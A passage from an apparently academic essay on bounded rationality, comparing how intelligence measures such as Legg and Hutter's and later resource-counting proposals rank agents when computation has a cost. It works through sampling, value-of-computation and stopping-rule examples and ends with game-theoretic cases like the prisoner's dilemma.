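Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. They describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for another. One agent always chooses at random. A second agent takes the unrewarded action for 100 rounds, then the rewarded action until round 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent has the higher total until round 200, after which the second agent is ahead. In the long run both receive the same average reward per round. With the limit on total reward, Legg and Hutter don't have to choose a time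 horizon, because each environment determines how much reward is available early and late.

The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward in an unknown environment, even though no program can compute all of its choices. Schaul and colleagues point out that the measure ignores computation, so two agents that act identically receive the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose each action.

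Nobody can compute the measure exactly either, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by generating random programs in a language with few symbols and averaging an agent's rewards in the environments they produce. Random generation makes short programs more likely, so a plain average already gives simple environments more weight. They limit each environment to 1,000 steps of computation per round, but the score still doesn't account for how much the agent computes.

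One of their techniques is useful in any comparison of agents, including one of net scores. They run both agents in the same sample of environments, so that neither gains from an easier draw. The variance of the estimated difference between agents A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance Cov(A, B) is positive if both agents tend to do well in the same environments. If each estimate has a variance of 1, separate samples give the difference a variance of 2. A shared sample with a covariance of 0.8 reduces it to 0.4.

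### Versions that count resources

Schaul and colleagues describe two ways to include computation time in such a measure. An assessor can give agents unlimited time and weight their performance by the resources they use, or give every agent the same time budget and score what it achieves. They consider weighting by resources seriously flawed because "hyperactive" agents can exploit it. Such an agent acts randomly but extremely fast, so the measure multiplies its low reward by a large number.

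They therefore choose a budget. Each agent gets a total time *T* in each environment and decides when to switch, irreversibly, from learning to evaluation. Only rewards from the evaluation phase count. If *n* is the number of environments in the sample, the score is

(1/*n*) × Σ V(*π*, *μ*, *T*)

where V is now the agent's average reward per completed episode. Environments with low complexity are more likely to enter the sample, and complexity includes running time:

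K(*μ*) = length(*μ*) + log time(*μ*)

With logarithms to base 2, an environment that takes twice as long to run is half as likely to appear.

This version rewards good average results within the budget. It averages results instead of summing them, so a hyperactive agent doesn't benefit from acting faster. It also doesn't penalize slowness, provided the agent finishes at least one episode. If each question in the invented example is an episode and *T* is 1,000 steps, Exact answers only ten questions but gets them all right, so it scores 1.00 on both kinds of question and ranks first.

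Schaul and colleagues suggest two ways to make slowness matter again. The environment can keep running while the agent computes, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's model. The assessor can also vary the budget, using a basic amount in half the tests, twice that amount in a quarter, four times in an eighth, and so on. With a basic budget of 25 steps, Exact has time to answer in only about a quarter of the tests and scores about 0.25 on both kinds of question. Sampler scores higher on both, with 0.90 and 0.35. Varying the budget thus penalizes slow agents without setting a penalty for each step.

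The researcher Ben Goertzel took the other route. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he restates a measure from 2010 called efficient pragmatic general intelligence:

Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *s*(*T*) × *η*(*Q*) × V(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*) / *Q*

Here *ν*(*μ*) is the probability of environment *μ*, and *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of goal *g* in it. The factor *s*(*T*) is 1 if *T* is a sensible period over which to judge that goal and 0 if not. *V* is the agent's expected reward in that period. *Q* combines the time, memory and energy used into one number, and *η*(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. The assessor chooses the weights, so they need not favour simple environments.

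The measure ranks agents by success per unit of resources. Guess comes first on yes-or-no questions and also on ten-option questions, where it scores 0.10 per step against 0.035 for Sampler and 0.01 for Exact. It therefore comes first whatever weights the assessor chooses, although Sampler dominates it when 0.005 is subtracted from the score for each step.

Dividing by *Q* before averaging also rewards irregular effort. An agent that is always right and takes 50 steps each time scores 1/50, or 0.02. If it instead took 1 step half the time and 99 steps the other half, it would still average 50 steps but would score about 0.505.

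Goertzel suggests instead treating time, memory, energy and success as separate goals and looking for agents that no other agent beats on all of them. This avoids the division but does little to rank the agents. Among Exact, Sampler and Guess, the more accurate agent always uses more steps, so none of them beats another on every goal, even on yes-or-no questions.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, combines the tasks first and then compares the total with power use. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i* and Pᵢ(*π*) is the agent's performance on it, from 0 to 1, then

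I(*π*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × Pᵢ(*π*)

Φ(*π*) = power / I(*π*) = energy / (*t* × I(*π*))

where *t* is the length of the period under study. A lower Φ is better, so the measure rewards agents that do well on heavily weighted tasks while drawing little power.

The choice of period *t* can reverse the programs' ranking. Suppose every step uses the same energy, the two kinds of question have equal weight, and the machine uses no energy when idle. If all three programs answer the same questions within the same hour, Guess has the best Φ because it uses the least energy per unit of success. If *t* is each program's own running time, all three draw the same power, and Exact has the best Φ because it is the most accurate.

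Perrier also derives a lower limit on Φ from physics:

Φ ≥ *e* × *F* / (*α* × *t*)

Here *e* is the least energy that erasing one bit can take, *F* is the factor by which real hardware exceeds that minimum, and *α* is the most success that one irreversible operation can yield. The derivation assumes that success can't grow faster than the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier admits it is unclear how generally this approach applies. Without a value for *α*, the formula can't be used to calculate a figure in watts.

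A more recent proposal makes the penalty for each extra unit of resources shrink as total use grows. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, scores a system by

*C*^α × *P*^β / [1 + ln(1 + *T*/*T*₀)]^γ

where *C* measures how compactly the system represents information, *P* measures how well it predicts, *T* is its resource use and *T*₀ is a reference amount. The exponents determine how much each part counts. If the three programs are equally compact, *P* is their success on yes-or-no questions and all exponents are 1, then Guess leads when *T*₀ is 1 step, Sampler leads when it is 100, and Exact leads when it is 10,000. The reference amount does much the same work as a price per step, and the assessor has to justify it in the same way.

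Some tests count an agent's moves but not the computation behind them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar game-like environments and measures efficiency only by the number of moves an agent needs to solve each one. This allows a direct comparison between people and machines and penalises blind trial and error. But an agent that computes for an hour before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

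### Where the weights come from

All these averages need weights, which the definition of bounded optimality doesn't supply. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, points out that the definition assumes a set of problems the agent can expect, with no obvious criterion for choosing the set. He argues for using the problems an agent would face in practical use, whether in software or in a robot. For a program that manages a person's finances, these would include trading shares and paying the mortgage. Das sees value in worst-case proofs and arbitrary test problems, but thinks that algorithms must eventually be tested on realistic ones.

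An agent can be the best overall without being the best at any single task, because all its tasks share the same limited resources. A program that scored 0.70 on yes-or-no questions and 0.48 on ten-option ones would trail Sampler on one kind and Exact on the other. With equal weights, its average of 0.59 would still be higher than either of theirs.

Giving every possible situation the same weight makes success useless for ranking agents. Suppose a program sees the answers to three yes-or-no questions and has to predict the fourth. Four answers can form 16 patterns. If all 16 are equally likely, the fourth answer is "yes" half the time whatever the first three were, so every method is right half the time on average. Computer scientists call results of this kind "no-free-lunch" theorems. In the best known, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that search methods that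 never repeat a guess perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given finite size.

When computation counts against a program, this tie goes to the program that computes least. A careful learner and a constant guesser both succeed half the time, but the guesser computes less. This doesn't justify guessing in practice, because equal weights amount to assuming that past answers carry no information about future ones, which is true of few real tasks.

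Legg and Hutter's weights avoid the tie by giving more weight to environments with short descriptions, which tend to have regularities an agent can learn. But the length of a description depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness observe that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more to those built from logical rules. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest description by at most a constant number of bits, but a difference of just 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

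In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of machine can put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale. To make AIXI fail, they construct an environment that gives no further reward if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward if it starts with any other. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. As a result, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

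A similar construction can bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, as close to the top score as the designer likes. It relies on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no further reward once the agent deviates. If only a fixed number of rounds count, some choice of machine gives all agents the same score. Any penalty for computation would then decide the ranking, as with the no-free-lunch theorems.

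Legg and Veness expected AIXI to score well on any machine, but they assumed that agents could train on samples from the test beforehand. They accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents. If they used a complex machine, they would want it to resemble the real world, so that each challenge counted in proportion to how likely it was. This is close to Das's answer and seems the best available for ranking agents that someone intends to use. Under it, two operators with different work can correctly rank the same agents differently.

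Dominance needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, there is an environment where one gets the maximum reward from then on and the other gets none. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but the same is true of every agent. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving software would drive better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

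Leike and Hutter's proof considers only rewards. Subtracting a penalty for computation lets dominance rank some programs again. If two programs always act alike and one always takes fewer steps, the one with fewer steps dominates. If success is scored between 0 and 1 and each step subtracts 0.005, a program that always takes more than 200 steps has a negative net score in every situation, so a program that does nothing and uses no computation dominates it.

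### Success beyond favourable situations

Greene's argument is about decision theories, which are rules for choosing actions, but it also applies to agent programs. Greene starts with Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either just a closed box or both the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box if it expected the person to take only the box, and has left it empty otherwise.

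People who follow evidential decision theory choose an act for what it indicates about the outcome, so they take only the closed box and usually leave with $1 million. People who follow causal decision theory choose an act for what it brings about. They take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and they usually leave with $1,000.

Defenders of the evidential theory ask their opponents why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Greene replies that the evidential theory's success does not generalise. In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. Followers of either theory would take both boxes whatever they saw inside, and the predictor expects this, so both groups usually get only $1,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 in either version usually gets $1 million in both.

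By the same reasoning, Sampler's lead on yes-or-no questions is not enough to make it the better program, because the lead disappears on ten-option questions. But generalising can't mean winning in every situation, since neither Exact nor Sampler does that. Greene suspects that no decision theory is best in every suitable situation either.

For agents with limited abilities, Greene proposes specifying a set of decision problems and a computation budget, given by the agent's cognitive abilities and a time limit, then ranking theories by their weighted average success across these problems. The ranking has to compare theories rather than single acts, because an act has the same results whatever process selected it. Greene does not specify the weights, so his proposal still needs something like Das's criterion.

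### Are tests that penalise thinking fair?

Greene excludes some situations as unfair. If a demon killed everyone who used causal decision theory, their deaths would not count against the theory. He compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the treatment. The patients on the placebo do better, but that is no evidence about whether the drug works. In a fair situation, the rewards and punishments can be described without mentioning the theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, whatever theory leads to that choice.

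It is less clear whether a situation may penalise thinking itself. A deadline is fair by Greene's standard, since it affects every agent that acts late, and he includes time limits among the conditions for testing limited agents. An electricity bill is a harder case, because two programs that make the same choices at the same moments can use different amounts of electricity. But the bill depends only on how much electricity a program uses, not on which program it is. It is more like a drug's side effect, which a fair trial should count, than like poison given by someone else.

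A demon that fined agents for deliberating, however little time or energy they used, would be penalizing the method of reasoning itself, which deadlines and electricity bills do not do. One way to tell these cases apart is to replace a program with another that takes the same actions at the same moments and uses the same resources. If the reward changes, it depends on how the program reasons.

Some ordinary situations also fail it. A friend may resent learning that someone considered whether helping was worth it before agreeing, even if the help arrived just as promptly. Das's criterion would include such friends if the agent is likely to meet them, but a strict reading of Greene's would exclude them. An operator choosing an assistant for these people has reason to count their reactions, though a researcher who wants to know how well a program reasons has reason not to.

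A test can be unfair even if every situation in it is fair. The environment that Leike and Hutter use against AIXI responds only to the agent's first action, so it passes Greene's test and the replacement test. The overall test is still unfair, because they chose that environment, and gave it nearly all the weight, based on what AIXI would do. As with the choice of costs, the remedy is to fix the situations and their weights before any agent runs.

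## How much thinking pays

When computation has a cost, an agent closer to the ideal agent does not necessarily get a higher net score. This is true whether it is close in its results, because its actions turn out nearly as well as the ideal agent's, or in its method, because it works through probabilities and utilities much as an exact calculation would. The net score depends on how much each further piece of thinking adds, which is easy to measure in agents that decide by sampling.

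### Deciding from a few samples

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel and, given everything the driver has learned about the traffic, the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. The ideal agent works out this probability, takes the bridge and is right 70 per cent of the time. A sampling agent imagines possible states of the traffic one at a time. The bridge is faster in seven out of ten of them on average, and the agent takes whichever route is faster in most of the states it imagines.

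If *p* is the probability that the more promising option is right, and *q* is the probability that most samples favour that option, the agent is right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the agent is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples *q* rises to 0.784, and with five to 0.837. In the table, a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The table omits even numbers of samples because a second sample can only confirm the first or produce a tie.

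| Samples | Right | Net score at 0.02 per sample | Net score at 0.01 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 0.510 | 0.580 |

When each sample costs 0.02, taking one sample is best, and among the agents that sample, those closer to the ideal rank lower. At 0.01 per sample, taking five is best by a small margin. Above 0.08, the agent should guess instead of sampling. Calculating the exact probability would make the agent right 70 per cent of the time, but at 0.02 per sample, this is better than taking one sample only if the calculation costs less than seven samples.

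In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many samples an agent should take when the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes and another decision is always waiting. They assumed that the agent doesn't know *p* and treats all its values as equally likely. One sample then makes the agent right 66.7 per cent of the time on average, three samples 70 per cent and five 71.4 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the ideal agent. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over a random guess.

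The best number of samples per decision depends on how long a sample takes compared with carrying out the decision. If acting takes 2 seconds and each sample takes a tenth of a second, an agent that takes one sample per decision makes about 1,143 right choices in an hour, compared with about 1,096 for three samples and 900 for none. If each wrong choice also cancels a right one, three samples score higher than one, by about 626 points to 571. When a sample takes as long as the action and mistakes carry no penalty, sampling can't increase the number of right choices. If each takes one second, an agent could make 100 random choices in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. With one sample per decision, it would have time for only 50 choices, so it could get at most 50 right.

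Vul and colleagues found that when a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as sampling. They speculate that a ratio near ten is plausible for laboratory experiments. With up to 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of ratios, but the best number rose to as many as 75 when sampling was very fast compared with acting.

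Taking a fixed number of samples is wasteful. With five, for example, the last two can't change the decision if the first three agree. Vul and colleagues also tested agents that stop once one option is far enough ahead. These agents earned slightly more than fixed-number agents when samples took little time, but the best average number of samples hardly changed. In the airport example, an agent that stops when one route leads by two samples is right 63.8 per cent of the time after an average of 3.4 samples. It uses fewer samples on average than the agent that always takes five, and it is right more often.

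An agent that takes one sample chooses each option as often as that option is likely to be right, which is the probability matching that people show with the two levers. To see whether people think more when more is at stake, Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 such experiments. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently participants chose the better option, and found that its logarithm had a correlation of 0.61 with the logarithm of the amount at stake. This shows that people choose more consistently when more is at stake, which fits the sampling account, but nobody observed the samples.

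The case for few samples also holds only if no rare outcome matters far more than the others. In Russian roulette, one of six chambers holds a bullet. An agent that imagines one chamber at random misses the bullet five times in six, and one that does so five times still misses it 40 per cent of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that an agent could imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Without a correction of this kind, an agent that ranks first on everyday choices could rank last once the comparison includes a situation like this.

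### Does a bounded agent have to imitate the ideal one?

The airport example assigns a fixed cost to each sample and treats drawing one as a simple operation. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) points out that producing even one perfect sample can be very hard. It describes an agent that starts from a first guess and improves it through small random adjustments, each with a cost. In many situations the best such agent stops early, which leaves its answer too close to the first guess. People make the same error, which psychologists call anchoring.

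Davis makes a more basic objection in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, arguing that a bounded agent need not approximate the ideal solution at all. For many common problems, even guaranteeing an approximate answer of a given accuracy is intractable, meaning the computation required soon outgrows any realistic machine as the problem gets larger. Where approximation is feasible, a simple rule that ignores probabilities may still do better with the same resources. Approximation can even take more computation than an exact calculation.

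Davis illustrates this last point with an observer who watches a shopper and tries to predict the next step. The shopper has *k* hidden goals, each with *M* possible values. An exact prediction has to consider every combination of goals, or *M*^*k* of them. A sampling observer instead simulates shoppers until one happens to take the same steps as the real one. If the observed steps have probability *P*, this takes 1/*P* simulations on average, and each simulation involves one random decision per goal and one per step. With ten possible values per goal and five steps, the costs are:

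| Goals | Probability of the observed steps | Combinations in an exact calculation | Random decisions for one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 800,000 |

Sampling takes far less computation than exact calculation when the shopper has many goals, but far more when the shopper does something unusual. An observer who has memorised what shoppers in this shop usually do next needs only one look-up, but must store an entry for every sequence of steps and relearn everything in another shop.

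*Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis* (Icard, 2014), an earlier simulation study, shows how well a crude method can do. Each agent saw a series of objects with several yes-or-no features and then guessed a hidden feature of a new object. An ideal agent would consider every way of sorting the objects into groups, but even ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Icard tested approximations that keep track of 1, 2, 5 or 10 possible groupings, and one that commits to the single most probable grouping. He also tested a "reflex" agent, which ignores groups and guesses from how often each answer was right for similar past objects.

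After three objects, the reflex agent came last, with 56.1 per cent right against 60.8 per cent for the agent with ten groupings. After 30 objects, the reflex agent was right 65.4 per cent of the time and beat the agents with one, two and five groupings. The agent with ten groupings still led with 66.2 per cent, but these figures don't include computation costs. That agent would keep its lead only if its extra computation cost less than 0.008 of a right answer.

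An agent can also match the ideal agent's results without using its method. In another of Icard's simulations, an agent estimated a quantity from a noisy reading. The ideal estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the quantity's long-run mean, which amounts to multiplying the reading by one number and adding another. An agent that learned these two numbers by trial and error did as well as the ideal calculation after about 100,000 trials, without ever representing a probability. Such an agent ranks high when it can practice easily, but low when it must perform well from the start.

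### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general measure of whether a further piece of thinking is worthwhile. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the computations involved. If the agent acts immediately after a single computation *x*, this is

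Value(*x*) = E[highest EU after *x*] − highest EU now − cost(*x*)

where EU is the expected utility of an action given the agent's beliefs, and E averages over the possible results of the computation.

Thinking improves a decision only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 5 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Without further thought, it should take the safe option. If a calculation would reveal what the risky option is worth, the agent would get 8 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 6.5. The calculation is therefore worth 1.5 minus the value of the computing resources it uses. If the risky option could be worth only 0 or 4, no result could change the choice, so the calculation would waste those resources.

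The agent should perform the most valuable computation available and act once none has positive value. *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces this approach to work by James Matheson in 1968, which built on Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information. Russell and Wefald used it to guide a program's search for moves in the board game Othello, with encouraging results. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models' reasoning.

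The full value of a computation is usually intractable to calculate because it depends on every computation that might follow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the common shortcut of valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards, as in the formula. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), agents that use this one-step value can plan better than agents that do no metareasoning. But the shortcut can make an agent stop too soon, for example when deciding how much evidence to read.

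### When to stop reading evidence

In Halpern and Pass's example, a person guesses a hidden bit after reading signals, each of which lowers the person's utility by *c*. Halpern and colleagues state that stopping eventually becomes the better choice, but leave out the details. We can work them out by assuming that each signal is right with probability 0.7 and that the bit is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1.

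Two opposite signals cancel, so the reader only needs to track the lead, which is how many more signals favour one value than the other. With a lead of *d*, the odds that the favoured value is right are (0.7/0.3)^*d* to 1. Leads of one, two, three and four give confidences of 70, 84.5, 92.7 and 96.7 per cent. The reader can't recover the cost of signals already read, so only the lead matters to the decision to continue. Further reading can't raise confidence by more than the remaining doubt, so the reader should certainly stop once the doubt is smaller than *c*.

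It often pays to stop sooner than that. If a reader stops at a lead of *T*, and each signal is right with probability *r*, the chance of a right answer is

*q* = *r*^*T* / (*r*^*T* + (1 − *r*)^*T*)

and the average number of signals is

*N* = *T*(2*q* − 1) / (2*r* − 1)

The second formula holds because the lead of the true value over the false one averages *T*(2*q* − 1) at the end, and each signal adds 2*r* − 1 to it on average. The net score is *q* − *cN*:

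| Stop at a lead of | Right | Average number of signals | Net score at *c* = 0.05 | Net score at *c* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 0.650 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.672 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.607 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.500 | 0.780 |

The best reader stops at a lead of two when each signal takes 0.05 off the score, and at a lead of three when each takes off 0.02. A reader who relied on the one-step value would stop after the first signal, however small the deduction, because a second signal can only strengthen the first or produce a tie, and neither is a reason to change the answer. Two more signals together could change it, but the one-step value covers only the next signal. With a deduction of 0.02 per signal, this mistake reduces the score from 0.799 to 0.680.

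Halpern and colleagues' reader decides in advance how many signals to read. If each signal takes 0.02 off the score, the best number is five, which scores 0.737. The score is higher if the reader continues until one value leads by three signals, because it then reads few signals in clear cases and more in mixed ones.

Both readers give early evidence too much weight by the ideal agent's standard. Suppose the first three signals favour 1 and the next seven favour 0. The reader who stops at a lead of three answers 1 without seeing the other seven, although anyone who read all ten would be 96.7 per cent confident in 0. Even so, when each signal read takes 0.02 off the score, no other way of reading has a higher average net score. A reader who always read 50 signals would almost never be wrong, but would lose 1.00 for reading them and end up with about zero.

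The same stopping rule can lead two readers to opposite answers. One starts out 70 per cent confident that the bit is 1, as if it had already seen one signal for 1, and the other starts out equally confident that it is 0. The same sequence of signals is available to both, with two for 1 followed by four for 0. The first reader reaches a lead of three for 1 after two signals, stops and answers 1. The second reaches a lead of one for 1 after two signals, then a lead of three for 0 after all six, and answers 0. Each ends up 92.7 per cent confident in its answer. If both had read all six signals, both would have favoured 0.

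Wilson's agents with limited memory behave similarly, so the biases alone don't show whether people are saving effort or running out of memory. Changing the stakes might help distinguish the two explanations. Doubling the prize has the same effect on the reader's choice as halving the cost of a signal. If a signal costs 0.02, doubling the prize would make the reader wait for a lead of four instead of three, so first impressions would matter less. A fixed memory limit gives no reason to expect this change, because doubling every payoff doesn't affect which program of a given size is best.

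### Adjusting the amount of thinking

No single amount of thinking suits every situation. Icard simulated 100,000 decisions with randomly generated probabilities and payoffs from 0 to 100. The penalty for each sample also varied, averaging 1.5. Seven agents each took a fixed number of samples, ranging from one to nine. An eighth, the metareasoner, looked at the penalty before starting. It took 15 samples if the penalty was below 0.5, nine if it was between 0.5 and 1, four if it was between 1 and 1.5, two if it was between 1.5 and 2.5, and one if it was above 2.5. Icard penalized the metareasoner by the equivalent of one extra sample for making this choice.

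After deductions for computation, the metareasoner averaged 68.5. The next best agents, which took two and three samples, each averaged 67.4, and the agent that took nine averaged 61.1. Without the deduction for choosing, the metareasoner averaged 70.6. With that deduction, it does not dominate the others in the sense used for comparing agents across situations. When the deduction is 2 points per sample, the metareasoner takes two samples but loses points for three, so it scores 2 points less than the agent that always takes two.

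The size of the metareasoner's lead is also uncertain. Icard drew the costs from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means spread evenly between 0 and 3, and mentions no lower limit. Unless the simulation had one, the cost was negative in about 13 per cent of decisions, so agents gained points by taking samples. The metareasoner takes the most samples when the cost is lowest, so it would have gained about 1.1 points more in this way than the agents with two and three samples. That is as large as its whole lead, but only about a third of its lead before the charge for choosing is subtracted.

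The invented example with two kinds of question shows when such a choice is worthwhile. A program called Switcher uses two steps, which cost 0.01, to recognise the kind of question. It then behaves like Sampler on yes-or-no questions and like Exact on ten-option ones.

| Program | Yes-or-no questions | Ten-option questions | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
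| Sampler | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Switcher | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.665 |

Switcher comes second on each kind of question but has the highest average score on most mixes of the two. If a fraction *p* of the questions are yes-or-no, it averages 0.49 + 0.35*p*, which is higher than Exact's score when *p* is above about 0.03 and higher than Sampler's when *p* is below 0.95. Outside that range, nearly all the questions are of one kind, and recognising the kind lowers Switcher's score by more than switching methods raises it.

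With equal weights, Switcher would stay ahead of Sampler even if recognition took many more steps than this, as long as it took fewer than 20. Switcher would also keep its lead if it misjudged almost a third of all questions, because treating a yes-or-no question as a ten-option one loses 0.35, and the opposite mistake loses 0.20.

Like the bounded-optimal chess program that wastes effort on some moves, Switcher wastes two steps on every yes-or-no question, where Sampler would have given the same answer in fewer steps. The best program can also choose worse actions than a rival in particular cases. Suppose a quiz draws from a million questions, each with ten equally likely answers, and a program has room to store 1,000 answers. The best program gets its 1,000 stored questions right and guesses the rest. For any question it gets wrong, another program of the same size stores the right answer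 but lacks one that the best program stores. Calling a single wrong answer a failure of bounded rationality therefore makes little sense without comparing whole programs.

### Deciding how to decide

The regress objection applies to Switcher too, because Switcher could first consider whether each question is worth the two steps of recognition. A program avoids the regress by following a fixed rule at some level. Switcher always spends two steps on recognition, and Icard's metareasoner always consults the same list of cost ranges. Another level of checking would also take computation, so it would have to save more than it used. If checking whether to attempt recognition took one step, the program would lose 0.005 each time and could save at most 0.01. The check would be worthwhile only if the program could skip recognition more than half the time without choosing a worse method.

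The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presents a related puzzle. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, imagines an agent at a fork that can go left, go right, or first calculate which way has the higher expected utility. Calculating leads to one of the same two actions, but at a cost. If the cost is *k*, the expected utility of calculating is

P(left) × [EU(left) − *k*] + P(right) × [EU(right) − *k*]

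where P(left) and P(right) are the probabilities that the calculation will favour each way. This is an average of the two direct options minus *k*, so it is always lower than the better of them. If going left is worth 10, going right is worth 6 and calculating costs 1, calculating brings at most 9. Expected utility theory thus seems to advise against ever calculating expected utilities. The argument assumes that the result of the calculation carries no information about the outside world, which is usually true because it depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

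Schwarz considers two replies. The first is that calculating is a way of choosing between left and right, so it should be compared only with other ways of choosing, such as trusting one's instincts, and not with going left. But then the agent has to choose a way of choosing, which brings back the regress. A person at a fork also seems able to simply go left. The second reply is that an ideal agent already knows what the calculation would show, so it never needs to calculate. An agent that doesn't know this must have incoherent probabilities, and then it is no longer clear that it should maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks we need a good model of bounded agents before we can say when they should calculate.

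One way around the puzzle is to compare programs from outside. Suppose that at half of all forks, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, and that these values are reversed at the other half. A program that always goes left averages 8. One that always calculates goes the better way each time and averages 9, after 1 is deducted for the calculation. The first program still does better at any fork where left is better, as Schwarz's argument implies. It does worse overall because it also goes left at the other forks, and it can't tell the two kinds apart without calculating. Calculation is worthwhile when one program has to deal with situations that call for different actions.

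The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, the philosopher Patricia Rich and their colleagues have argued that finding the best program can itself be intractable, for evolution and learning as well as for a designer. If they are right, we cannot safely assume that people or animals have the best programs their brains could run, even if natural selection has favoured better ones.

An assessor who only ranks existing programs does not have to search through all possible ones. Testing five programs in 1,000 situations takes 5,000 runs. Searching every 1,000-bit program would mean testing 2^1000 programs, a number with 302 digits.

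The ranking doesn't show how much better an untested program might do, but there is a limit, because no program's net score can exceed the ideal agent's success. With equal weights, the ideal agent scores 1.00 on the invented questions and Switcher scores 0.665, so no program can beat Switcher by more than 0.335. The largest achievable margin could be far smaller, since part of that gap may come from computation that no program can avoid.

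## When rivals also pay for computation

The letters, quiz questions and traffic in the earlier examples do not compete with the agent that deals with them. An opponent in a game does, and the agent's score depends on the program the opponent uses. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai (2006), in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, give the example of two people who will play a computer chess match for $100,000. Each first buys either program A for $10,000 or program B for $50,000. White wins 55 per cent of the time if both use A, 51 per cent if both use B, 93 per cent if only White has B and 13 per cent if only Black has it. Subtracting the price of the program from the expected prize gives these net scores, in thousands of dollars:

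| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | White 45, Black 35 | White 3, Black 37 |
| White buys B | White 43, Black −3 | White 1, Black −1 |

White does better buying A, whichever program Black buys, because B adds 38 percentage points to White's chance of winning but costs $40,000 more. Black does better buying B, which adds 42 points to Black's chance. If White buys A and Black buys B, Black wins 87 per cent of the time and ends up $34,000 ahead, even though White is more likely to win when both use the same program.

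In this match, each player has a program that is best against either opponent, but often no such program exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own score by 2 and lowers the other's by 8.

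Suppose four programs play this game for ten rounds. Cooperator always cooperates and Defector always defects. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Counter plays like Tit for Tat until the last round, when it defects. The table shows each program's total score before any computation cost, with the average in the last column.

| Program | Against Tit for Tat | Against Defector | Against Cooperator | Against Counter | Average |
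|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | −32 | 30 | 22 | 12.5 |
| Defector | −22 | −30 | 50 | −22 | −6 |
| Cooperator | 30 | −50 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Counter | 32 | −32 | 32 | 24 | 14 |

Defector ranks first against Defector and Cooperator but last against the other two. If a fraction *x* of opponents play Tit for Tat and the rest are Defectors, Tit for Tat averages 62*x* − 32 and Defector averages 8*x* − 30. Tit for Tat scores higher when *x* exceeds 1/27, or about 4 per cent. If Tit for Tat also lost 7 points for its memory, it would score higher only when *x* exceeded 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

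### Why ideal players defect

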